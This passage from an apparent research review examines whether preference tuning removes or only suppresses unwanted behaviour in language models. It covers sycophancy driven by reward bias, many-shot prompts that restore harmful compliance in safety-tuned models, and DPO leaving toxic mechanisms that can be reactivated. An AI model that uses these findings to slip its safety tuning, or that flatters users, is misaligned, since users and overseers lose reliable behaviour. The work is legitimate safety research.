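Light tuning increases sycophancy here because agreement gets a higher reward on average, but heavier tuning reduces it because the answers with the highest reward are corrections. If a behaviour had a lower average reward but included the highest-reward answers, light tuning could reduce it and heavier tuning could make it grow again. A trend that developers measure at one β may not continue at another.

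The bias in the reward can come from the people who compare answers. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that labellers prefer the agreeing one. The reward can therefore favour correction on average even when labellers choose agreement in most comparisons. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of such comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where the error is glaring. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, which slightly favours correction.

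Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer. They generated 128 answers per prompt, half with an instruction to support the user and half with an instruction to be accurate, and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Some of this gap may be due to style, since the instruction to support the user could also make answers warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment.

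They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a separate model, Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This confirms that the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's, although the same reward model was used to measure the gap and select the answers. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one over the full set of prompts. This is weaker evidence for the formula because it comes from one pair of models, and the reward was higher for correction on most prompts in the first experiment.

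The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty of β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing answers whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. In the example at β = 2, the penalty is 0.40, and the share of agreeing answers falls from 34% back to 30%. Of all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the one tuned with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the original optimum. The penalty stops tuning from increasing sycophancy but does not reduce the sycophancy already in the reference model.

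### Pass@k and the dispute over new abilities

Researchers have compared models before and after tuning most thoroughly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check thousands of answers. These studies examine whether tuning adds abilities that developers want, rather than whether it removes behaviours, but they also help show whether it only reweights. If it does, every solution the tuned model finds should already have some probability under the starting model.

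The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Testers normally draw n answers per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem before averaging. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

A model's pass@k can rise at small k while falling at large k. Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each of them in 10% of attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 has risen from 10% to 45%, but its pass@100 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

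In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | New problems: pass@256 |
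| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The untuned Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. From these and similar results, Yue and colleagues conclude that current training helps the model find solutions the base model could already produce more efficiently, but adds no new ones.

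Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, at least one line of reasoning was sound for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. Programming problems are much harder to pass by luck, and they showed the same pattern.

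Exact reweighting would not lower pass@256. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective raises the odds of a correct answer on every training problem, so pass@k rises at every k. The fall in pass@256 on the training problems therefore shows that the run departed from exact reweighting towards removal, although many readers take these results to show that reinforcement learning only reweights.

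Part of the reason is that these runs had no KL penalty, and another is probably limited sampling. At 128 problems per step and eight answers per problem, 450 steps provide about 230 answers to each problem. A solution that the model finds once in 250 attempts may never appear in those samples, while training on other problems changes the shared weights and can make it rarer. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty. A coefficient this small sets almost no lower limit on any answer's probability, but that does not explain why the result was worse than with no penalty.

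Exact reweighting can also make an ability look new. Suppose the starting model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who drew 1,000 answers would see no success about 90% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model multiplies the odds of success by about 22,000 and solves the problem 69% of the time. A tester who sampled from both models could easily conclude that training had created the ability.

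### What longer training adds

The 2025 paper that introduced ProRL claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands a model's reasoning boundaries. Unlike the runs in the table, ProRL uses a KL penalty, though its developers periodically reset the reference model. They also started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger system, rather than from a base model.

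In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include several of ProRL's developers, recorded which problems each model solved at least once. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per mathematics problem and up to 16,384 for some other tasks.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
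| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Some gains and losses would appear even if training had changed nothing. If a model solves a problem once in 4,096 attempts on average, and we sample two batches of 4,096 answers, there is a 47% chance that only one batch will contain a correct answer. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot account for ProRL's 175 losses and 48 gains. The difference for Phi-4 is much less convincing, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. For OLMo 2, it would occur about one time in seven.

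ProRL solved 39 problems outside mathematics that its starting model did not, compared with 9 in mathematics. On three types of puzzle, including one on colouring graphs, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead over the starting model even at the largest number of attempts. On another graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems in one attempt, up from 12% before training, but the starting model also reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of problems with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

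Further training does not reliably widen the set of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO on a set of olympiad problems. The number of problems it had become able to solve fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at the end, while the number it could no longer solve rose from 22 to 61.

Some work from 2026 takes a middle position. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the model before this training solved 23.5% of them in one attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper attributes most of the improvement from short training to better formatting, and finds a modest real gain in reasoning after sustained training. *Curriculum Reinforcement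 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that training plays a larger role than Yue and colleagues allow.

*Select and Improve* (2026) shows in a controlled experiment that the starting model can limit what training achieves. The researchers taught models to solve artificial arithmetic problems by reasoning forwards, backwards, or both, and then applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only models and 50% for the backward-only ones. Models taught both strategies reached nearly perfect accuracy, because reinforcement learning could select the better strategy for each type of problem.

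Training on new text can teach a model strategies that selecting among its own outputs cannot. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) they tested. Supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers can therefore introduce behaviours that were practically absent from the reference model, whether these are mathematical skills or unwanted behaviours.

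### Comparing probabilities token by token

Researchers can also compare the models' probabilities directly, without waiting for rare answers to appear. They feed the tuned model's answer to the base model one token at a time and check which next token the base model ranks first. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) used this method and found that the two models agreed on the top token at most positions. The differences were mostly stylistic, in words such as connecting phrases and safety disclaimers. This fits Lambert's description of preference tuning as largely about style.

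A tuned model and its base model can agree on most tokens and still behave very differently. Suppose the tuned model begins its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 98% of the time, and the base model does so 2% of the time. After the first word of a refusal, both models might choose the same next 49 tokens. They would then agree on 49 of the 50 positions, or 98%. The comparison shows how the base model continues the tuned model's opening, but tuning may have changed the opening itself.

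Studies of reasoning find similar continuity between models before and after tuning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tracks keywords that mark complex reasoning during reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, the keyword ratio was already about 0.1 before the first training step and rose during training.

Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

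$$\mathrm{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

T is the number of tokens in the answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gives every token in the answer a probability of 1. For two AIME problems, the base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers matched the lower end of the range for its own answers. The researchers infer that the base model was already likely to write such answers.

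Low perplexity under the base model is weak evidence that the base model would produce a tuned model's answer, because perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer depends on one unusual idea, and the base model assigns a probability of one in a million to the token that introduces it. That token raises the answer's perplexity by only 1.4%, so the perplexity would look ordinary even though the base model would almost never produce an answer with that idea.

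Changes in perplexity on a fixed text are more informative, because they show whether training made that text more or less likely. Wu and colleagues used ProRL and its starting model to measure the perplexity of solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. For AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model had solved, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after training. For olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. Training therefore made whole solutions less likely on the problems the model stopped solving, which suggests that those losses were not just an accident of sampling.

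Tuning can make a model less certain about each word while making its final answers more uniform. Across several mathematics tests, ProRL's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. The entropy of its final answers, a measure of their spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66, but the average entropy of its next-token choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Varied wording therefore does not guarantee that a tuned model still produces the full range of its original answers.

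### How much of the old distribution survives

Training can also weaken behaviour unrelated to the new task. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan distinguish two forms of this forgetting. An old behaviour may lose its share of the model's output, or keep its share but change in character.

In their model, supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone ideally drives the old behaviour's share, w, to zero, but a finite run approaches zero slowly. When old and new outputs never overlap, w adds log(1/(1 − w)) to the training loss. If gradient descent adjusts the log-odds of w, then

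$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-w^2(1-w)$$

Cutting w from 1% to 0.01% takes about 9,900 units of training time, and cutting it to 0.0001% takes about 990,000 more. So an actual run would only suppress the behaviour, even where the ideal result is complete removal.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty corresponds to a reverse KL objective. Under this objective, the best value of w is the old behaviour's share of the target distribution. The model keeps the old behaviour because the target includes it.

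Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that models forget less when training moves them a shorter KL distance on the new task, which is consistent with this account. This retention is a disadvantage for developers who want to remove a behaviour, because reinforcement learning that preserves skills unrelated to the task will tend to preserve unrelated unwanted behaviours too.

In supervised fine-tuning, replay (mixing in old examples) at a 5% share moves the best value of w from zero to 5%. Under the reverse KL objective, replay does not change the ideal result, but it helps when batches are small. If an old behaviour has a 1% share, about half the batches of 64 samples contain no example of it, and a series of such batches can push training towards the new behaviour alone.

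These results are theoretical, and one experiment with real networks seems to conflict with them. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO. On Minerva, a test of scientific and mathematical problems, the model gained 28 solvable problems and lost 18 after supervised fine-tuning, while it gained 12 and lost 34 after DAPO. Coverage stayed the same or rose on all six tests after supervised fine-tuning, but fell on four after DAPO.

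The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of loss. In the theory, the new examples don't contain the old behaviour, whereas in the experiment, the fine-tuning data covered the same subject as the tests. Supervised fine-tuning could widen the range of mathematics a model can produce and still weaken its French. To predict whether an unwanted behaviour will survive, a developer needs to know whether the training examples contain it, how the reward scores it, and which algorithm is used.

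### What sampling cannot show

If a behaviour has probability s on a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. At s = 10⁻⁵, there is only a 1% chance of seeing it in a thousand answers. A tester who doesn't see it in a thousand answers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 answers without the behaviour, and no number of such answers can lower it to zero.

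Sampling settings can hide even fairly common behaviour. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and with top-p at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. Suppose the first token of a rude reply has a probability of 1% and the first token of a polite one has 99%. At top-p 0.95 the sampler keeps only the polite token, so the rude reply never appears, however many replies are sampled. Without top-p, it would appear about once in a hundred replies.

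A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can avoid this problem for any particular text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This can distinguish a probability of 10⁻³⁰ from one of 10⁻⁶⁰, both far too small to measure by sampling. But a behaviour usually covers an enormous number of texts. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings a tester thinks of gives only a lower bound on the behaviour's total probability, and most of that total may lie in wordings nobody has tried.

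Rare behaviour can matter when a model has many users. If a service receives ten million prompts a day, and each has a 10⁻⁵ probability of producing some harmful reply, that reply will appear about a hundred times a day. A test with a thousand answers would probably have missed it.

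## Experiments on how behaviour changes with prompt length

If the theorems on long prompts describe real models, a few sentences of ill-behaved text could bring out a behaviour too rare to find by repeating the same question. Researchers have tested this by lengthening the prompt step by step and recording how the replies change.

### Llama 2 and the stand-ins for its components

Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF. As a stand-in for the model's ill-behaved component, P₋, they fine-tuned a copy of the chat model on statements that show an unwanted trait, from a public collection by Perez and colleagues (2022). As a stand-in for the other component, P₊, they used the chat model itself, which already showed the opposite trait. They did this for two traits in the collection, agreeableness and attitudes to immigration.

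They then generated prompts with P₋ and measured how far the two models' continuations diverged after each one. κ was about 20 nats per sentence for agreeableness and roughly half that for immigration. At 20 nats, a typical continuation from P₋ is about 500 million times more likely under P₋ than under P₊. They measured only the first eight tokens of each continuation, so a whole sentence could carry more evidence. The evidence also varied little enough from sentence to sentence (v was about a third of κ) that most long texts from P₋ should work as prompts.

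A second experiment treated the chat model as the whole mixture. The researchers took ten prompts of at least ten sentences from an ill-behaved stand-in, sampled 32 replies after each sentence, and judged by hand whether the first sentence of each reply was good or bad. Every reply was good after one sentence of prompt, but the share of good replies then fell along an S-shaped curve, with the shift at about three sentences. Meanwhile, the KL divergence of the chat model from the stand-in fell towards zero. When the researchers put Llama 2's default instructions in front of the prompt, the shift came about one sentence later. This delay is in the direction Theorem 2 predicts, but a test with one prefix cannot show whether the delay grows in proportion to the prefix's length.

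These results show that a short run of bad text can switch a tuned model from good behaviour to bad, but they are weaker evidence that the model is a mixture. Once a model's output is nearly the same as the stand-in's, it must behave as badly as the stand-in, whatever the mechanism. A model that only imitated the style of its prompt could also produce both curves.

There is also a stricter test of whether a stand-in could be a component. If the model P contains P₋ with weight α, then P(s) is at least αP₋(s) for every text s, and so

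$$\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P(s)}\;\le\;\log\frac1\alpha$$

The evidence for P₋ over the whole model can never exceed log(1/α), however long the text, so the sentence-by-sentence divergences can add up to at most log(1/α). Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) from the divergence before any prompt and got values from 18 to 30. But a linear fall from 24 nats to zero over three sentences adds up to 24 + 16 + 8 = 48 nats. If the stand-in were a true component, α would be at most e⁻⁴⁸, far below the e⁻²⁴ estimated from the starting value.

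The mismatch is worse in the first experiment, where the divergence between the stand-in and the chat model stayed near 20 nats as the prompt grew. If it stays there for five sentences, α is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so for practical purposes the chat model did not contain that stand-in.

The two experiments used different text formats. In the first, Wolf and colleagues deliberately chose a format in which the chat model resisted bad text, because they needed the model to serve as P₊. In the second, they used a format in which the model yielded to such text. The number of bad sentences in a prompt therefore does not by itself determine the outcome, even for one model and one trait, and the figure of three sentences is specific to one format.

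### Whether tuning makes bad behaviour easier to single out

Wolf and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had not been tuned for chat. Bad replies appeared after a single sentence and became more common gradually, without the chat model's abrupt shift. From the falling divergence they estimated κ at between 1 and 2, about five times smaller than the estimate from the same kind of fit on the chat model. (The higher figure of 20 for the chat model came from the other method, so it is not the right one for this comparison.)

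Taken at face value, these numbers support the conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour rarer (a lower α) but easier to single out (a higher κ). The evidence is weak, however. The two models received prompts in different formats, and the chat model's resistance depends on the format. The estimates of κ and α are also linked, because both come from one fitted line. If two models converge on the stand-in after three sentences, but one starts five times further away, the line for that model is five times as steep. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and two traits.

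### A law for examples in the prompt

Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that safety-tuned models become steadily more likely to show an unwanted behaviour as a prompt contains more examples of it. They described the growth with a power law. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a different curve from Bayes' rule. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. For two components, and with α again as the prior weight of the one that produces the behaviour, their law is

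$$p(n)=\frac{\alpha\,q_1^{\,Kn+1}+(1-\alpha)\,q_0^{\,Kn+1}}{\alpha\,q_1^{\,Kn}+(1-\alpha)\,q_0^{\,Kn}}$$

Here p(n) is the probability the model gives to another example of the behaviour after seeing n examples. The component that produces the behaviour gives each example a probability of q₁, and the rest of the model gives it q₀. The learning rate K sets the size of the update from each example. Arora and colleagues added K because an example usually has several tokens and some examples are more informative than others.

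Each example multiplies the odds of the first component by (q₁/q₀)ᴷ, so K log(q₁/q₀) corresponds to κ in the theorems. As n grows, p(n) approaches q₁, so q₁ is a ceiling on the behaviour. Tuning could lower the prior, slow the learning or lower the ceiling, and these have very different consequences. The next table starts from a hypothetical model with q₀ = 0.1.

| Model | α | K | q₁ | Examples until even odds | Ceiling |
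| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before tuning | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 31 | 90% |
| Lower prior | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 63 | 90% |
| Slower learning | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.9 | 314 | 90% |
| Lower ceiling | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 20% |

Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of examples the prompt needs to bring it out. If the model learns from those examples at a tenth of the rate, the prompt must be ten times as long, which may exceed the model's context window. Only a lower ceiling on the behaviour's probability keeps it uncommon however many examples the prompt contains.

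### Suppressing a behaviour and restoring it in small networks

Arora and colleagues tested the law in a setting where the true answer was known, by training small GPT-2-style networks on artificial text. Five hidden Markov models, a type of random process, each generated a fifth of the text from a vocabulary of 50 symbols. The researchers then showed each network a series of short sequences from one process and recorded how well it predicted the last symbol of each. Networks with fewer than three layers did not learn from the examples. For the others, the fitted priors were roughly equal across the five processes, which matches their equal shares of the training text.

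The Bayesian law and three rivals, including two power laws, fitted the full curves about equally well, with errors of just under 3% of the average probability. The Bayesian law forecast better when fitted to only the first 5% of a curve, predicting the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the simple power law. But the power law did slightly better on average when both were fitted to the first 10% (4.2% against 4.4%).

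The next experiments suppressed four of the five processes and tried to restore them. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the networks only on text from the favoured process. A small amount of fine-tuning changed the priors strongly but left most of the networks' knowledge of the other processes intact, so examples in the prompt could restore them. With more fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process and q₁ fell for the others. Enough fine-tuning also suppressed learning from the examples, though larger networks needed more of it before this happened. This fits what Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan derived for supervised fine-tuning.

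In the other experiment, Arora and colleagues used DPO, with text from the favoured process as the preferred answer and text from another process as the rejected one. Each answer was a whole document written from an empty prompt. If the reward depended only on which process wrote the document, exact reweighting would change the five shares but not the processes themselves. In practice, DPO changed both. It lowered q₁ for every process, including the favoured one, probably because it trains the model to widen the gap in likelihood between two answers, which can happen while both become less likely. All the laws fitted worse with more DPO training, and the Bayesian law's average error rose from about 5% with the least training to 12% with the most.

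Even in a setting built from five clean components, preference tuning did more than reweight them. Examples in the prompt easily reversed light tuning, but heavy tuning damaged the networks' knowledge of what it suppressed. These networks had at most 114 million parameters, and the heaviest fine-tuning used as much data as five passes through the pretraining text. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning of real models may be too small, relative to pretraining, to cause this damage.

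### What tuning changed in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. They filled the prompts with as many examples as would fit in a window of up to 8,192 tokens. Of the six tests, three used yes-or-no questions about Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, two measured reasoning, and one used harmful requests.

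On the trait questions, the law's error was between 1% and 11% of the average probability. On the harmful requests it ranged from 19% to 121%, so for some models the law hardly described the data. The researchers also measured compliance with these requests indirectly, by recording the probability of one fixed opening to a compliant reply without checking what followed. Averaged over all the tests, most differences between the four laws were not significant.

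To find out what tuning had changed, they compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The tuned version had lower priors for the harmful requests and all three traits, but with enough examples the unwanted component still came to dominate. They conclude that tuning changed only the prior, but the fitted values for K and q₁ in their appendix do not support this.

| Test | K, base | K, tuned | q₁, base | q₁, tuned |
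| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges for the traits cover answers that match the trait and answers that oppose it, which the researchers fitted together.)

After tuning, the learning rate K more than doubled on harmful requests but fell to between a quarter and two-fifths of its former value on the three traits. K alone does not determine how fast a model learns, because the evidence per example is K log(q₁/q₀). Suppose that for psychopathy q₀ is 0.4 in the base model and 0.1 in the tuned one. Each example then provides about 0.06 nats of evidence before tuning and 0.15 after it, although K has fallen by more than half. A higher K therefore need not mean a higher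 κ. If it did, the result on harmful requests would favour the conjecture that tuning makes bad behaviour easier to single out, and the results on the traits would count against it. Different combinations of K, q₁ and q₀ can also produce similar curves, so comparing a single pair of models cannot establish which of these quantities tuning changed.

The ceilings help show whether tuning only lowers α, which leaves the ceiling unchanged, or penalises each bad reply anew, which lowers it. On harmful requests the ceiling fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 8.5. In the earlier calculation, this corresponds to a Δ/β of about 2.1, a weak penalty that persisted through the long prompt. On the traits the ceiling rose to nearly 1, with no sign of a persisting penalty. The harmful-request result needs caution because it rests on a fixed opening phrase and Llama's tuning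 involved more than one KL-penalised stage. A penalty of that size would still leave the behaviour common once the prompt held enough examples.

### How evidence accumulates

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, allow each further example to count for less than the one before. In their model, the log odds of a behaviour after n examples are

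$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+c\,n^{1-\eta}$$

where c sets the strength of the evidence and η, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it weakens. (They use α for the exponent η.) This is the same kind of decay that Wolf and colleagues allow in the relaxed version of their theorem. Suppose α is 0.1% and c is 1. If the evidence never weakened, the behaviour would reach even odds after about 7 examples. With η = ½ it takes about 48.

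Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions about five traits, three of them the same as in the previous study. As the number of examples rose towards 128, the probability of answering in line with the trait changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's activations. In their mathematical model, steering acts like a change in the prior, so a vector that shifts the prior 2 nats towards the trait would cut the 48 examples in the calculation above to 24. Near the tipping point, a small change in the prompt or the steering can therefore switch the behaviour.

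The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's measured probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit. This did not test the predictions on new traits or longer prompts. The researchers also chose tasks on which they expected the model to reach nearly 100% within 128 examples. The result therefore supports the shape of the curve where examples do restore a behaviour, but it cannot show how many suppressed behaviours return this way.

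These curves describe models from 2023 and 2024 and may not apply to current ones. If a developer's training includes long runs of bad examples, the penalty no longer has to generalise from short prompts, and the tipping point could move or the ceiling could fall. Current models can also read far more text than the few thousand tokens in these tests, so weak evidence can accumulate over a longer prompt. All of these experiments scored only the start of a reply (its first sentence, a set phrase or a single word), and a model that begins to comply after a long prompt may still not give a complete harmful answer.

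### Whether models update as Bayesians do

The theorems and the fitted laws both treat a prompt as evidence, but they use Bayes' rule differently. In the theorems, the rule is an identity. Once a model's distribution over whole texts is split into two components, the formula for their odds after a prompt follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every model. A real model may, however, lack components that keep the same character over a long text. The fitted laws also assume that, within a component, each example is a separate draw from a fixed distribution.

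Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test an assumption of this kind. They consider exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. Write Z for a single result and z₁ to zₙ for those already seen. A Bayesian predictor of such data must satisfy the martingale property for every k:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

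Suppose a model is given 50 coin flips and assigns heads a 70% chance on the next one. If it then generates 25 more flips and forecasts again with those flips in its context, the new forecast may differ in any single run. The average forecast over many runs must still be 70%, because the model has received no new information about the coin.

Falck and colleagues applied the test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models up to GPT-4. Most models passed with 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more frequent with 100 generated flips. Every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecast in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The largest GPT-3 model did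 better than either of them on the coin flips, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain the difference.

Small errors at each step may partly explain why models depart from Bayesian behaviour on long sequences. A model with a 1% chance of departing at each step will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. The results do not refute the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, which does not require exchangeable data. But they are evidence against treating a fitted α or K as a fixed quantity inside the model, especially when the prompt is long.

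Findings from 2026 are also divided. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes controlled tests in which small transformers come close to the exact Bayesian answer. According to the paper, such results, and an earlier proof for ideal predictors trained on hidden Markov models, do not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. They tested whether models' beliefs were consistent with each other and whether models could recover a known correct answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, attributes the conflicting findings to differences in pretraining data and prompt design.

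A good fit to an S-shaped curve cannot establish whether a model's learning is Bayesian, since laws with no Bayesian derivation fit the same data about as well. Arora and colleagues therefore claim only that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning. The uncertainty matters most when someone extrapolates from short prompts to long ones, because a model that overreacts to examples would reach the tipping point sooner than the fitted law predicts, while one that soon stops learning from them might never reach it.

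## Evidence from network internals and from further training

Two networks can give every text the same probability and still work differently inside. For example, one might form an insulting reply in its middle layers and override it near the end, while the other never forms it. The KL penalty is the same for both because it depends only on their output probabilities. The reweighting theorem therefore determines how often an ideal tuned model insults people, but not whether its weights still contain the mechanism for producing insults. To find that out, researchers examine the internals of tuned networks, or train the networks further and measure how quickly a behaviour returns.

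### Toxic vectors after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic text in GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 24 layers. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of 4,096 units called neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector v_i in the weights, and the block adds these vectors to the network's internal state x:

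$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,v_i$$

The number m_i(x) is the neuron's activation, which depends on the text so far. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal state, then picked the 128 vectors closest to the direction it learned. Several of them promoted curse words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors as the model wrote cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors help cause toxic text.

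DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic vectors. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers moved the model's internal state away from the region that activates those vectors. Making seven of them easier to activate raised the score to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. This used no new training examples, so the model cannot have relearned toxicity, and DPO had suppressed the behaviour without removing the weights that produce it.

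Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the study on larger and newer models and found that the toxic neurons account for little of the effect. They set the activations of each untuned model's 256 most toxic neurons to their values after DPO and measured how much of DPO's improvement this reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall due to the 256 neurons |
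| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% |

The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them wrote less in the toxic direction and the others wrote more, for a net reduction. Yang and colleagues correct the account of where the suppression happens, but they also found that the weight vectors hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO. That similarity still allows a change about 14% as long as the vector itself. Their results support the view that DPO leaves the mechanisms that produce toxicity in place, although they did not test whether reactivating them restores toxicity in the newer models.

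Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL term keeps the weight changes small and spread out by discouraging each weight from moving far. But the KL term measures changes in outputs, so it does not penalise a large change in the weights that leaves the outputs the same. A low learning rate and a short run (training converged after about 6,000 pairs) could also explain the small changes. Runs that differ only in β would help to separate these explanations.

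### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance. In one experiment, a model learned in pretraining to count the letters a, b or c in a string, but saw very few examples of counting b. The researchers then fine-tuned it only to count b, on strings that always contained one more b than a. The model could therefore get every answer right by counting a and adding one.

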